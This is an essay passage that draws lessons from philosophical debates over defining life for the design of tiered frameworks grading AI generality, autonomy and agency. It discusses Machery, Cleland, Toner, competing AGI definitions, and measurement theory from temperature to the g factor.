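# What failed definitions of life teach about levels of AI generality, autonomy and agency

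## Background: definitions of life and levels of AI

A tiered framework for artificial intelligence (AI) sorts AI systems into ordered levels, usually by how well they perform, how wide a range of tasks they can do, or how far they act without human direction. Companies, universities and public bodies have published many such frameworks since 2023, and some companies have tied safety rules to the levels. The underlying terms "general intelligence", "autonomy" and "agent" still have no agreed definitions.

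Biologists and philosophers have had similar trouble defining "life" for much longer, at least since Aristotle. Brack (2025), in *Reflections on Keywords*, puts the number of definitions at over 100, often conflicting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* puts it at perhaps thousands. None is generally accepted. People still ran experiments and space missions that relied on one definition or another, and anyone who now has to build, use or judge a framework of AI levels can learn from their long record of trial and error.

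### Kinds of definition

Some disputes about what "life" means turn out to be disputes about what a definition is supposed to do. The philosopher Machery (2011), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, separates two kinds. A classificatory definition is a list of properties, each necessary and all together sufficient, for belonging to a category. The stock example is "bachelor": an unmarried adult human male. Take away any one of those properties and the person is not a bachelor; supply them all and he is. A causal definition does the same sorting, but its properties must also explain why the members of the category are the way they are. Water is H2O, and that molecular structure accounts for a great deal else about water, such as its boiling at 100 °C. (Being unmarried explains rather little about bachelors.)

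People adopt a working definition, or operational definition, to guide a particular study or test, without claiming that it is final. For example, a clinic might count any temperature of 38 °C or more as a fever. The cutoff lets staff record fevers consistently, though they don't think anything significant changes between 37.9 and 38 °C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers often decline to call these definitions at all, because a working definition can be acceptable despite counterexamples that would refute a classificatory one.

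Stipulative definitions fix a meaning by decision. In *Defining ‘Life’* (2002), the philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba give the example of a triangle in Euclid's geometry, a plane figure with three straight sides. They observe that this definition holds even though the things people call triangles in daily life never have perfectly straight sides. Laws and contracts often stipulate meanings too. "Adult" has no exact boundary in ordinary speech, so a voting law sets one at eighteen.

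"Water" also differs from "bachelor" in naming a natural kind, a category whose members belong together because of nature rather than human convention. The features by which people recognize a member of a natural kind can mislead them, whereas in a conventional category those features fully determine membership. Cleland and Chyba give the example of jade. People long used one word for two stones, jadeite and nephrite, until chemical analysis and the microscope showed that they were different minerals. Likewise, someone who lived before molecular theory and defined water as the wet, odorless, tasteless stuff that quenches thirst could not have excluded another liquid with the same features. Most researchers take life to be a natural kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but Cleland and Chyba leave the question open.

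### The main families of life definition

Metabolic definitions identify life with a system's use of energy to build and maintain itself out of materials from its surroundings. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* repeats a compact version from the chemist Steven Benner, in which metabolism is the ability to use free energy to turn matter "without" into matter "within". Thermodynamic definitions start from physics instead: a living thing keeps itself in an ordered state, out of equilibrium with its environment, and it needs a continuous supply of energy to stay there. (Fire is an awkward case for the first family and crystals for the second.)

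Darwinian definitions of life center on evolution by natural selection. The best known is the so-called NASA definition. In the wording that the biochemist Gerald Joyce published in 1994, life is "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". NASA's *Life on Other Planets*, a page for the general public, uses "self-sustaining" instead of "self-sustained" and omits "undergoing". It also calls the definition non-binding and says that NASA does not use it to design missions.

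Joyce denies that he invented the NASA definition of life. In an interview with Mullen (2013), *Forming a Definition for Life*, he traced it to a twelve-member panel that advised NASA's exobiology program around 1992. The members had talked at length about looking for life and trying to make it, and they asked each other what "it" was. Nobody voted on an answer. Joyce then mentioned the definition in the foreword to a book, and people have cited that foreword ever since. According to the abstract of *The Origin, Extension, and Future of the “NASA Definition” of Life*, reproduced by Cowing (2026), the foreword introduced the definition in four sentences, and the only later defense of it is an online interview with Joyce.

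Joyce explained the definition to Mullen term by term. "Chemical" excludes life that consists only of software, which NASA did not expect to find on Mars. "Capable" applies to a population, not an individual, and means that an observer does not have to see evolution happening. "Self-sustained" means that the system must contain all the information it needs to evolve. RNA that evolves in a test tube does not meet this condition, because the protein enzymes that copy it evolved somewhere else. The definition does not mention metabolism, but Joyce thinks it is implied, since nothing can replicate without a flow of energy. *Q&A*, a 2010 article on synthetic biology and risk, reports that the panelists instead used "self-sustaining" to mean that living things must not depend on an intelligent keeper to provide for them.

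The remaining family of definitions is the textbook checklist, which most people first meet at school. Its usual entries are energy use, growth, reproduction, and the ability to sense, react to and adapt to the environment (Abbott and Persson, 2026, *The problem of defining life*). In 2002 the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed a more abstract list, the "seven pillars of life", which Koh and Ling (2013) summarize in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*. The first pillar is a program, an organized plan of the system's ingredients and how they interact over time. On Earth, DNA carries this program. The second is improvisation, a way to change the program. The third is compartmentalization, a boundary between the living thing and everything else. The fourth, energy, drives the metabolism, and the fifth, regeneration, makes up for wear and tear through repair or reproduction. The sixth is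 adaptability, the quick response to a hazard, such as pulling a hand out of a fire, when improvisation would be far too slow. The last, seclusion, keeps the many chemical processes inside the system from interfering with each other.

### Why people wanted a definition

Any search for life on another planet rests on assumptions about what life is and which observations would be evidence of it, as Cleland and Chyba point out. For example, the Viking landers, which NASA put on Mars in 1976, looked for signs of microbial metabolism. Researchers studying the origin of life also need a definition, because it determines which event they are trying to explain. Under the Darwinian definition, life began when Darwinian evolution began, whereas under a metabolic definition it could have begun earlier.

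Other people wanted to make life. Synthetic biologists assemble chemical systems simpler than any bacterium and want to know when one of them is alive. A definition can affect their lab work. Machery describes a group of chemists who adopted Joyce's wording and concluded that their molecules ought to replicate exponentially, since Darwinian selection seemed to require that. Artificial life researchers work with software. In Thomas Ray's Tierra project of the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves with variations and competed for computer memory, and Ray proposed that these programs were living creatures.

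Machery finds the same three difficulties in all these fields. Researchers cannot tell whether borderline cases are alive, which he calls the vagueness issue. They do not know which properties of familiar organisms are essential and which are merely typical. They also want to know what to build or look for. Researchers hoped a definition would resolve all three difficulties.

Ethics gave people another reason to define life. If every living being has rights, as some environmental ethicists have proposed, then what counts as living has moral consequences. People also invoke the word in arguments over stem cells, abortion and euthanasia. Physicians did settle on an operational criterion for the end of life, whole-brain death, after decades of debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a decision rather than a discovery, because the shared understanding changed while the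 facts stayed the same.

### Levels of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Legg co-wrote. There is no agreed threshold. OpenAI's charter sets it at outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

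The term "agent" is no more settled. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, present both definitions and add that researchers have used the word in disparate ways since it entered computer science in the 1970s.

A tiered framework replaces the yes-or-no question with ranked levels. The idea is older than the current AI boom. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and then to the levels of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, which industry and regulators use. In *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind researchers introduced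 their "Levels of AGI", which they explicitly modeled on the driving levels.

These frameworks grade four main properties. Performance is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people, and generality is the range of different tasks it can do. Morris and colleagues combine the two, and their performance levels run from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile, which is a set of separate scores that are not merged into one level. Their profile has ten dimensions, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, rates AI on nine human abilities, each with five levels.

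Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval in a given setting. A widely borrowed scheme by Feng and colleagues grades it by the user's role, from an "operator" who directs every action at the lowest level to an "observer" who can only monitor at the highest. Authors differ most on agency, the capacity to pursue goals by acting on an environment. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) grades agency separately from autonomy, on a five-level scale of how far a system's actions can reach. Lassiter and Bent use a broader notion, "agenticness", with autonomy as one of its five dimensions.

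Companies, university researchers and legislators have all published scales for AI. Google DeepMind is a company laboratory, while Lassiter and Bent are at Duke University. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels" modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and attached containment and deployment measures to each. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies uses of AI by risk rather than systems by ability.

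These proposals have fairly consistent aims. Morris and colleagues want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, and they intend each level to have its own tests and list of risks. Burnell and colleagues complain that without a clear measure, people both underestimate and overhype current systems, and policymakers have little to base policy on. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, also intended for policymakers, describes the indicators as groundwork for a "PISA for AI", named after the organization's international tests of school students. Lassiter and Bent also have ordinary users in mind, and cite a study in which people hesitated to give an agent any instructions because they could not predict how much it would do.

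### What kind of number a level is

Levels are usually numbered, and numbers can hold very different amounts of information. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the standard classification in 1946, which has four types of scale. A nominal scale names categories without ranking them, such as blood groups A and B. An ordinal scale gives an order but not the size of the gaps. In a race, for example, the runner in second place may have finished a stride or a minute behind the winner. An interval scale has equal gaps but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale has equal gaps and a true zero, so a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one.

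The OECD's levels are ordinal because they run from the easiest capabilities to the hardest. A system at level 4 is ahead of one at level 2, but it makes no sense to call it "twice as capable". Morris and colleagues define their upper levels by percentiles, which also give only rank. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group, but the percentile doesn't show by how much. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5, a 2025 model, a single score of 57%, and a reader cannot tell from the figure alone what type of scale it is on.

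### The parallel

Both fields have many competing criteria for a familiar word, and practical decisions depend on whether the word applies. Such a decision might be whether a reading from Mars counts as a detection of life, or whether a company may release an AI model and under what safeguards. The parallel is an inference and may fail at some points. The AI frameworks have other origins: Morris and colleagues started from driving automation, Anthropic from biosafety, and *A Definition of AGI* from a psychological theory of human cognition.

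## Deciding what the framework is for

Anyone sorting AI systems into levels should start from a decision that somebody has to make, such as whether to release a model or whether a contract clause has come into force. They can then ask whether that decision requires a definition of AGI at all. Many researchers who set out to define life never asked the equivalent question, and Machery thinks they wasted time, energy and money as a result. He argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless, and much of his argument still makes sense with "AGI" in place of "life".

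### Machery's dilemma

"Life" can mean the everyday concept people use when they judge that an oak is alive and a table is not. It can also mean a scientific concept that belongs to a theory, as "molecule" and "virus" do. Machery argues that nobody can define the everyday concept, and that defining the scientific one may be possible but would be pointless.

Machery complains that researchers switch between the scientific and everyday concepts of life. They present their definitions as science, then reject each other's definitions with counterexamples from common sense. For example, the biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that flames and vortices keep their form while the molecules in them change, which is a problem for any definition based on metabolism alone. This objection works only if both sides already agree that a flame is not alive. That agreement can't come from their theories,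 since they disagree about those, so Machery concludes that it comes from the everyday concept.

Suppose the everyday concept is the one to define. Almost all psychologists have abandoned the view, held by most who studied concepts before the 1970s, that people classify things by consulting definitions in their heads. One reason Machery lists is that attempts to define concepts have repeatedly failed. Philosophers have tried to define knowledge and justice for two thousand years without agreeing on a definition of either, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that even a concept as ordinary as painting is hard to define because someone can always find a counterexample to the latest proposal.

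Fodor and three colleagues also published timing experiments in 1980. If "murder" means "kill intentionally" plus some further conditions, and people understand the word by unpacking that definition, they should take longer to process "murder" than "kill". They found that people process both words at the same speed.

The best-known evidence is the typicality effect. People classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than atypical ones, so they recognize that a robin is a bird faster than they recognize that a penguin is. A list of necessary and sufficient properties gives no reason to expect this, since a penguin meets every condition as fully as a robin does.

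The experiments are weaker evidence than the long record of failed definitions. People might store a familiar definition as a single unit, in which case "murder" would take no longer to process than "kill", and Machery grants this reply for the sake of argument. Typicality effects also occur for concepts that clearly have definitions. The psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447. Machery answers that when a concept is a definition, people can state it. They can explain what makes a number odd or a man a bachelor, but nobody can do this for life, and he sees no reason to think that life has a definition people hold but can't state.

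He adds that it doesn't matter which of the current theories of concepts is correct, because none of them includes a property that a thing must have to count as alive. According to the prototype theory, people compare a new thing with a summary of typical features, and according to the exemplar theory, they compare it with individual examples they remember. Other psychologists think that people look for the category that best explains what they observe, that concepts consist of stored perceptions, or that several of these accounts are true together.

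One could still try to write a definition that fits most everyday judgments, whether or not anybody has that definition in mind. This requires discarding the judgments that don't fit. There are many ways to choose which to discard, each yielding a different definition, and Machery sees no principled way to pick among them. He seems right, but his argument only affects people who want a definition to agree with ordinary judgment. A voting law, for example, can set adulthood at eighteen without matching everyday judgments about who is an adult.

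### Many sciences, many definitions

The alternative is to define life as a scientific concept instead of relying on everyday judgment. Machery objects that this produces an "embarrassment of riches", since different fields need different definitions. Researchers on the origin of life, who study things simpler than any cell, want a permissive definition. Artificial life researchers should want a demanding one, because passing an easy test proves very little. The Darwinian definition suits a laboratory where chemists can watch molecules evolve, but a lander on another planet doesn't operate long enough to observe evolution.

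Machery considers several ways to get back to a single definition. One is to require a living thing to satisfy all the scientific definitions, but that might cover only things everyone already calls alive, which would not help with borderline cases. Another is to accept anything that satisfies at least one of them, but that just adds another definition. A third is to choose the scientific definition closest to everyday usage. The scientific definitions probably differ mainly on cases where everyday usage gives no clear answer, so this would not settle much.

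He is more hopeful about disputes within a single discipline, where people share tools and questions and can expect progress to bring agreement. This may be too optimistic. Abbott and Persson report an informal survey of 40 professional biologists at Lund University, who split almost evenly on whether viruses are alive, although most introductory textbooks state flatly that they are not. The survey is small and unpublished, but Abbott and Persson also note that recent research on the origin of viruses has not clarified the question.

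The weakest step in Machery's argument is the last one, from "there will be many definitions" to "defining life is pointless". It follows only if the goal was to find one definition for everybody. Machery comes close to admitting this. He is sympathetic to letting each discipline use its own definition, but he counts this as a concession because it leaves no way to decide between the definitions. But someone designing an instrument for Mars doesn't have to decide between them.

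Biologists already work this way with "species". One common definition groups together organisms that can mate and produce fertile offspring. Abbott and Persson explain that lions and tigers can produce partly fertile hybrids but don't do so in the wild. The definition is therefore of little use for studying how the two animals will cope with climate change, but highly relevant for studying how genetic incompatibilities between them evolved. Many biologists accept several definitions and choose one according to the question they are studying.

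### Replies from scientific practice

Bich and Green (2016), in *Is defining life pointless?*, defend operational definitions of life as research tools. These definitions build criteria for life into a theoretical model that researchers can connect to what they can do and observe. Bich and Green would judge such a definition by its influence on what researchers study and how they evaluate results. Schoenmakers (2023), in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, explains that they want "satisficing" criteria as well as necessary ones. A satisficing criterion is the minimum researchers need to reach a particular goal, and they don't have to believe it would be sufficient for anyone else's goal.

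A definition can also turn out to be bad by this standard. The chemists who adopted Joyce's wording and concluded that their molecules ought to replicate exponentially let a definition influence their research. If another kind of replication turns out to be a more promising route to a living system, the definition will have led them to work on the wrong kind.

Some researchers say they have managed without a definition of life. Schoenmakers quotes the biologist Jack Szostak, who studies how chemistry turned into biology, as saying he has not seen that attempts to define life have "contributed at all" to understanding it. The ecologist Rob Hengeveld never felt the need for a definition when he studied ground beetles. He adds that nobody had to define the Moon to understand its origin.

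*What are definitions of life good for?* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2017) argues that critics such as Machery and Cleland wrongly assume that a definition of life is mainly a way to sort things into living and nonliving. The paper describes three other uses, including these two. A theoretical definition gathers ideas and results around one central concept, such as autonomy. A transdisciplinary definition helps people from different fields talk to each other, and the paper's example is the NASA definition. Vagueness is useful in this role because chemists and astronomers can understand "self-sustaining" somewhat differently and still work together.

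Their remaining type is the diagnostic definition, which researchers use to decide what to look for when they can only observe something indirectly. Astronomers study planets around other stars mostly through the spectrum of their light, so a diagnostic definition for that work focuses on gases that carbon-based life could be expected to produce. It would be a poor account of what life is, but astronomers can use a telescope to check whether a planet meets it.

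Alba Amilburu, Álvaro Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo object that a merely useful definition cannot separate life from nonlife or unify biology, and that biology needs a definition that does both in order to advance. Schoenmakers replies that biologists have explained a great deal about living things without having a unified theory or settling where life begins. The reply is convincing, although it also gives some support to Szostak and Hengeveld.

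Smith (2016), in *Life is hard*, named the view of Machery's camp "definitional pessimism". He notes that philosophers dispute the ideal of necessary and sufficient conditions, which comes from logic and the physical sciences and may not suit biology. He also argues, more practically, that the evidence the pessimists want, such as a second example of life, will take a very long time to arrive, and scientists will keep using definitions in the meantime. If philosophers scold them for it, they will only stop stating their definitions openly, and then nobody can criticize those definitions. The same seems likely with AI. An evaluator who refuses to define "autonomous" still has to decide which actions count as autonomous, and will end up applying a definition that nobody else can inspect.

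### Dropping the word

The astrobiologist Jan Spacek and Carol Cleland debated in a series of short articles whether the word "life" causes so much trouble that people should stop using it. In *Why the term ‘life’ is useless in astrobiology*, Spacek (2022) says the word has "negative utility". He imagines a headline announcing life on Venus. Readers picture tropical forests, then learn that the discovery consists of carbon polymers that evolve for about six months in droplets of sulfuric acid. He also imagines a fleet of self-copying robots on its way to devour the solar system. Under the Darwinian definition, the robots are not alive if they never evolved, but they would be just as dangerous.

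Spacek would rather have astrobiologists name what they are looking for, such as genetic polymers in Martian ice. He suspects that they keep the word "life" out of tradition, sentiment and laziness, and because it brings in money. As a compromise, he suggests that they state at the start of each paper what they mean by "life".

Spacek was responding to *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’* (Cleland, 2022), which argues that scientists can use a word well without being able to define it. Cleland concedes that life may turn out not to be a natural kind, in which case scientists might drop the word, as mineralogists dropped "jade". Jewelers kept it because they care about the color and texture that the two stones called jade share. In a comment under Cleland's article, Spacek asked what anyone would gain or lose by using the word "life" if someone found a complex, evolving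 chemistry that doesn't need water.

Cleland (2022) replied a week later in *Why the term ‘life’ is important to research in astrobiology*, warning that replacing "life" with terms from current biochemistry would keep astrobiologists from recognizing unfamiliar forms of life. Those terms are based on a single example, life on Earth, which may not be typical. The broader word at least lets astrobiologists ask whether something strange might be alive.

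Spacek and Cleland later argued in person for a couple of days, and neither gave way. Yet Spacek (2024), in *Spacek vs. Cleland*, reports that they both advise astrobiologists to look for anomalies. In a comment on that article, Janusz Petkowski describes anomalies as things that don't fit current understanding of a planet's environment, such as an unexpected gas. Cleland hopes that enough of them will one day support a theory of life, while Spacek is content to describe them and leave the label to philosophers. Their dispute about the word "life" would affect what they tell the public after a search, but not what anyone should look for next.

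So part of Machery's dilemma still holds. No single definition of life is likely to match everyday judgment and also serve every discipline, and people should stop looking for one that does both. But a group may still need a definition for a particular job, even if other groups can work without one.

### One claim, six answers

The psychological half of the dilemma applies only loosely to AGI, because the experiments concerned ordinary words and AGI began as a technical term. The half about competing disciplines applies much better. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term has brought controversy rather than shared goals. Researchers disagree about what AGI is, the motives of people who make claims about it, and the ideas of intelligence and generality it rests on.

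Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested how much the choice of definition matters by assessing one claim under five families of definition and one position that rejects the question. The claim was that current generative AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed it from arguments that circulated between 2023 and 2025, so it is not a quotation from any one person.

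| Family | What counts as achievement | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing cognitive tasks as well as people or better | Can be certified, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI has widely replaced labor |
| Capability levels (Morris and colleagues) | A position on scales of performance and generality | Not certified; the systems rated were "Emerging", below "Competent" |
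| Psychometric (*A Definition of AGI*) | Matching a well-educated adult across all the main cognitive abilities | Not certified, because of serious gaps such as long-term memory |
| Skill acquisition (François Chollet) | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Not certified; the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of puzzles that people find easy |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since no single threshold is available | No verdict |

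Much of the disagreement comes from two readings of "well-educated adult". Under a performance definition, a system has to beat such an adult on a chosen set of tasks. Under the psychometric definition, it has to match the adult on everything, so strength elsewhere can't make up for a poor memory. Someone who claims that a system matches a well-educated adult gets credit for the harder test when the system has taken only the easier one. A defender can answer that the harder test is unreasonably strict, since a system might do most of what educated adults are paid to do and still fail it. Aguilera Briones accepts that this answer has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over the other, which people should make openly.

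Aguilera Briones also rated each family as low, partial or high on five criteria, such as whether the definition provides a usable test and whether it specifies the people it compares AI with. No family scored high on all five. The performance family, which most readily supports the claim, scored low on four. A separate audit covers who sets and certifies each definition.

Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim and assigned all the ratings. Nobody else has yet applied the criteria to check whether they get the same results, and Aguilera Briones says the exercise is not a validation. The verdicts in the table deserve more trust than the ratings, because three of them rest on results that other people published. The performance verdict deserves less trust, because Aguilera Briones built the claim out of a performance standard, which makes it unsurprising that a performance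 definition can certify it.

The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems might be classified differently. If a system eventually satisfied all five families of definitions, the choice between them would no longer affect the answer. Until then, any claim that AGI has or hasn't arrived depends on a choice of definition, even if that choice is unstated.

### Does ambiguity mean that AGI is close?

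The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that "AGI" used to be a helpful term and no longer is. She compared it to a fuzzy cloud of many related ideas. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, each AI system did one thing, such as filtering spam or reading zip codes. All the ideas in the cloud were far away in roughly the same direction, so people could use the term without saying exactly which idea they meant.

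Toner thinks today's systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. This stage might have been brief if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a graduate, because systems would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI abilities are very uneven, so systems could meet different definitions many years apart. Since April 2025, serious people have announced several times that AGI has arrived, while others still think it is a decade or more away.

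She finds some fuzzy words useful, such as love and justice, but objects that three people can now discuss AGI while one means a chatbot with tools, another means AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a conscious machine. She recommends naming the milestone that matters to the argument. Someone worried about runaway progress could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about permanent job losses could talk about AI that adapts as well as people do.

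Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, drew a different lesson in June 2026. He compared approaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, where what counts as arriving becomes less clear as you get closer. He took this as a sign that the destination is near, not that it is incoherent. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* made the same argument in January 2025, using the analogy of a holiday in New York. Travelers who live far away easily agree to buy plane tickets to New York. As the trip approaches, they find that some meant the state and others the city, and eventually they argue about which seats to book at which theater.

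One reader of *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* joked that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming will look like, so it must be near too. The objection is fair, because disagreement alone doesn't show how near something is. Biologists have argued about whether viruses are alive ever since they were discovered, without getting closer to an answer. The comparison to a drive to the Bay Area therefore needs separate evidence that the car has been getting closer. There is such evidence for AI, since systems have met some definitions that earlier ones failed.

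Toner could accept all of this. A term can refer to something real and still be too broad to be useful up close, as "the Bay Area" is for a driver who has already reached San Jose and needs an address. Even if AI is close to meeting one definition, it may be far from meeting others. Aguilera Briones cites expert forecasts that give a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but don't give the same chance to the full automation of labor until 2116. Those forecasts date from 2023 and are probably out of date, but the change in wording still moved the answer by 69 years.

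### Matching the framework to the decision

Aguilera Briones judges definitions by how well they could settle a public dispute, and notes that other purposes need other standards. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness. Forecasters need a definition tied to measurable trends. People who want early protection from a danger should accept some false alarms, which would be a serious fault in a definition meant to settle whether AGI has arrived.

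Most of these purposes don't require a definition of AGI. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not it is good at other tasks, so a company can decide whether to release it without asking how general it is. A contract that makes payments depend on "AGI" does need a definition, because the parties have to know when the condition is met. The table below extends this reasoning to five common purposes. Its pairings are inferences from the arguments above, and no single author proposes them.

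| Purpose | What the framework needs | Does it need a definition of AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking research | Separate measures that stay the same from year to year, so that results remain comparable | No |
| Deciding on release | Thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, low enough to give early warning | No |
| Law | A stipulated boundary that officials and courts can apply to borderline cases | Only if the law uses the term |
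| Contract | A condition that both parties can check, and an agreed judge for disputes | Only if the contract uses the term |
| Public communication | A plain description of what a system can and cannot do | No, but anyone who uses the term should say what they mean by it |

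## Checking whether the thing graded is one thing

A framework that puts AI systems on a single scale assumes that they differ in a single quantity. One number is enough to rank people by height, but it can't fully capture athletic ability. A marathon runner is better at running and a weightlifter is better at lifting, so any ranking of the two depends on how much someone cares about each. Anyone designing a framework can check whether general ability is more like height or athletic ability before assigning levels. Researchers trying to define life have been stuck on a similar question, and Cleland and Chyba's comparison with water explains why.

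### Water before chemistry

Cleland and Chyba argue that a natural kind such as water can't be defined by agreement, as "bachelor" can. Someone trying to define water in the seventeenth century could list only properties that people could see, feel and taste, such as being liquid, clear, odorless and able to dissolve many things. They had no way to know which of these was essential. Alvarado (2023), in *¿Es la vida una clase natural?*, repeats Cleland's example of the alchemists, who thought the power to dissolve things was the central property and therefore counted nitric acid as a form of water, *aqua fortis*. The list also left it unclear whether ice and steam were water. Thinking harder about it could not have revealed that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen.

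Molecular theory ended the argument over what water is. "Water is H2O" began as a conjecture that chemists could test. It applies to ice and steam as well as the liquid, and it helps explain why stream water and ocean water behave differently. Cleland and Chyba think our understanding of life today is like our understanding of water before molecular theory. Biologists can list the features by which they recognize living things, but they have no theory of which ones are essential. Until they have one, Cleland and Chyba expect the disputes to continue.

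Such a theory is hard to build from one example. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor, so a feature they share might be essential to life or just an accident they all inherited. Cleland calls this the "N = 1" problem.

The argument holds only if life is a natural kind, and Cleland and Chyba accept that it may not be. If it isn't, there is no hidden nature for a theory to discover, and the definition will always be a choice about how to use the word.

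### Is life a natural kind?

Alvarado assumes that life is a natural kind but argues that, even so, Cleland goes too far in rejecting definitions. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, he holds that people give a natural-kind word its meaning by pointing at a sample, so "water" means whatever is the same kind of stuff as the sample. Translators can render Aristotle's word *hydor* as "water" because he was pointing at the same stuff, although he falsely believed it was one of the basic elements. If the word had meant "a basic element that is cold and moist", chemists would have discovered that water doesn't exist.

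Alvarado agrees with Cleland that a list of conditions can't give the meaning of "life", but argues that a successful theory could still produce what philosophers call a real definition, which states what a thing is, as "H2O" does for water. That definition would come at the end of the research. This seems right, and the two disagree fairly little, since Cleland wants a theory too.

Alvarado cites a 2021 study by Claus Beisbart and Kevin Reuter, who asked adults with no biology training about life. Growth, feeding and reproduction came to mind most readily, but people treated being made of cells or organic molecules as more central. They evidently use "life" as if it named something with a hidden nature, but that doesn't show that there is such a kind. People could have used "jade" the same way, and jade turned out to be two minerals. Alvarado admits that when people point at living things,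 they may be pointing at no natural kind, or at several.

One reason to suspect this is that some of the usual marks of life can occur without the others. A mule has a metabolism but cannot reproduce. Cleland and Chyba also mention Freeman Dyson's hypothesis that the earliest creatures were made of protein and could metabolize and make rough copies of themselves before anything could copy itself exactly. If Dyson was right, metabolism and Darwinian evolution began at different times, and "life" may cover two things that now usually occur together.

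Other philosophers doubt the category itself. In *The meaning of 'life'*, Dupré (2025) thinks of living things as processes, which typically have vague boundaries. *Nothing Is Alive (We Only Say So)* (2017) argues that "being alive" is not a genuine property and only reflects how people think and talk. If so, researchers could stop looking for a definition and study the interesting properties of things directly.

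The philosopher Carlos Mariscal and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle, whose proposal Alvarado also mentions, instead treat life as one particular thing, the lineage that descends from the last universal common ancestor. A mule belongs to it because of its parents, whatever the mule can or can't do. An organism on Mars with a separate origin would not belong to it, and calling that organism "alive" would mean only that it resembled life on Earth in ways astrobiologists found interesting. The proposal fits the evidence well, because the lineage is the one thing everybody agrees exists. But it doesn't help people designing a mission to Mars, who still have to decide which resemblances to look for.

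These arguments don't rule out that life is a natural kind. Ice is water even though it doesn't flow, so a member of a natural kind can lack one of the kind's usual visible features. Whether life can be graded in levels depends on what life is, though this is an inference, since none of these authors discusses grading. If life is a single underlying property, it might come in degrees. If metabolism and evolution are separate things, they need separate scales. If life is a lineage, levels make no sense, because an organism either descends from the common ancestor or doesn't.

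### Temperature

The history of temperature gives good reason to think that measuring general ability need not wait for a theory of intelligence, though the water argument might suggest that it should. Physicians and weather observers were using thermometers while scholars still disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a motion of particles. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang explains how this was possible in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

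People first judged temperature by how warm things felt. The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, had no numbers and gave only an ordinal scale, showing which of two things was warmer. They mostly agreed with what people felt. Where they didn't, people learned to trust the instrument, since lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just been in ice water.

Assigning numbers to temperature was harder. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that give the same readings in ice and in steam will differ by several degrees halfway between. An experimenter would already have to know the true temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms.

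In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way around this that didn't depend on any theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of one type still agreed when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air inside them, so he preferred those. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines. The air thermometers were close to his scale, and physicists used the theory to correct the small remaining differences. Chang calls this process, in which measurement and theory repeatedly correct each other, epistemic iteration.

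Thermometers also helped to show that people had been confusing temperature with the amount of heat. In the 1760s Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any warmer.

All this worked because instruments with different faults gave converging results. An error caused by the glass would vary with the kind of glass. People could also catch a bad instrument by comparing it with others. For example, water is densest at about 4 °C, so a water thermometer can give the same reading at two different temperatures.

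Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, correctly objects that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. But early thermometers didn't have reliably equal steps either, and they still measured something. A more useful test for AI is whether different instruments agree.

### The g factor

Psychologists have studied a version of this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, contributed to all the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the later evidence, in which one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores and predicts how they do at school and work.

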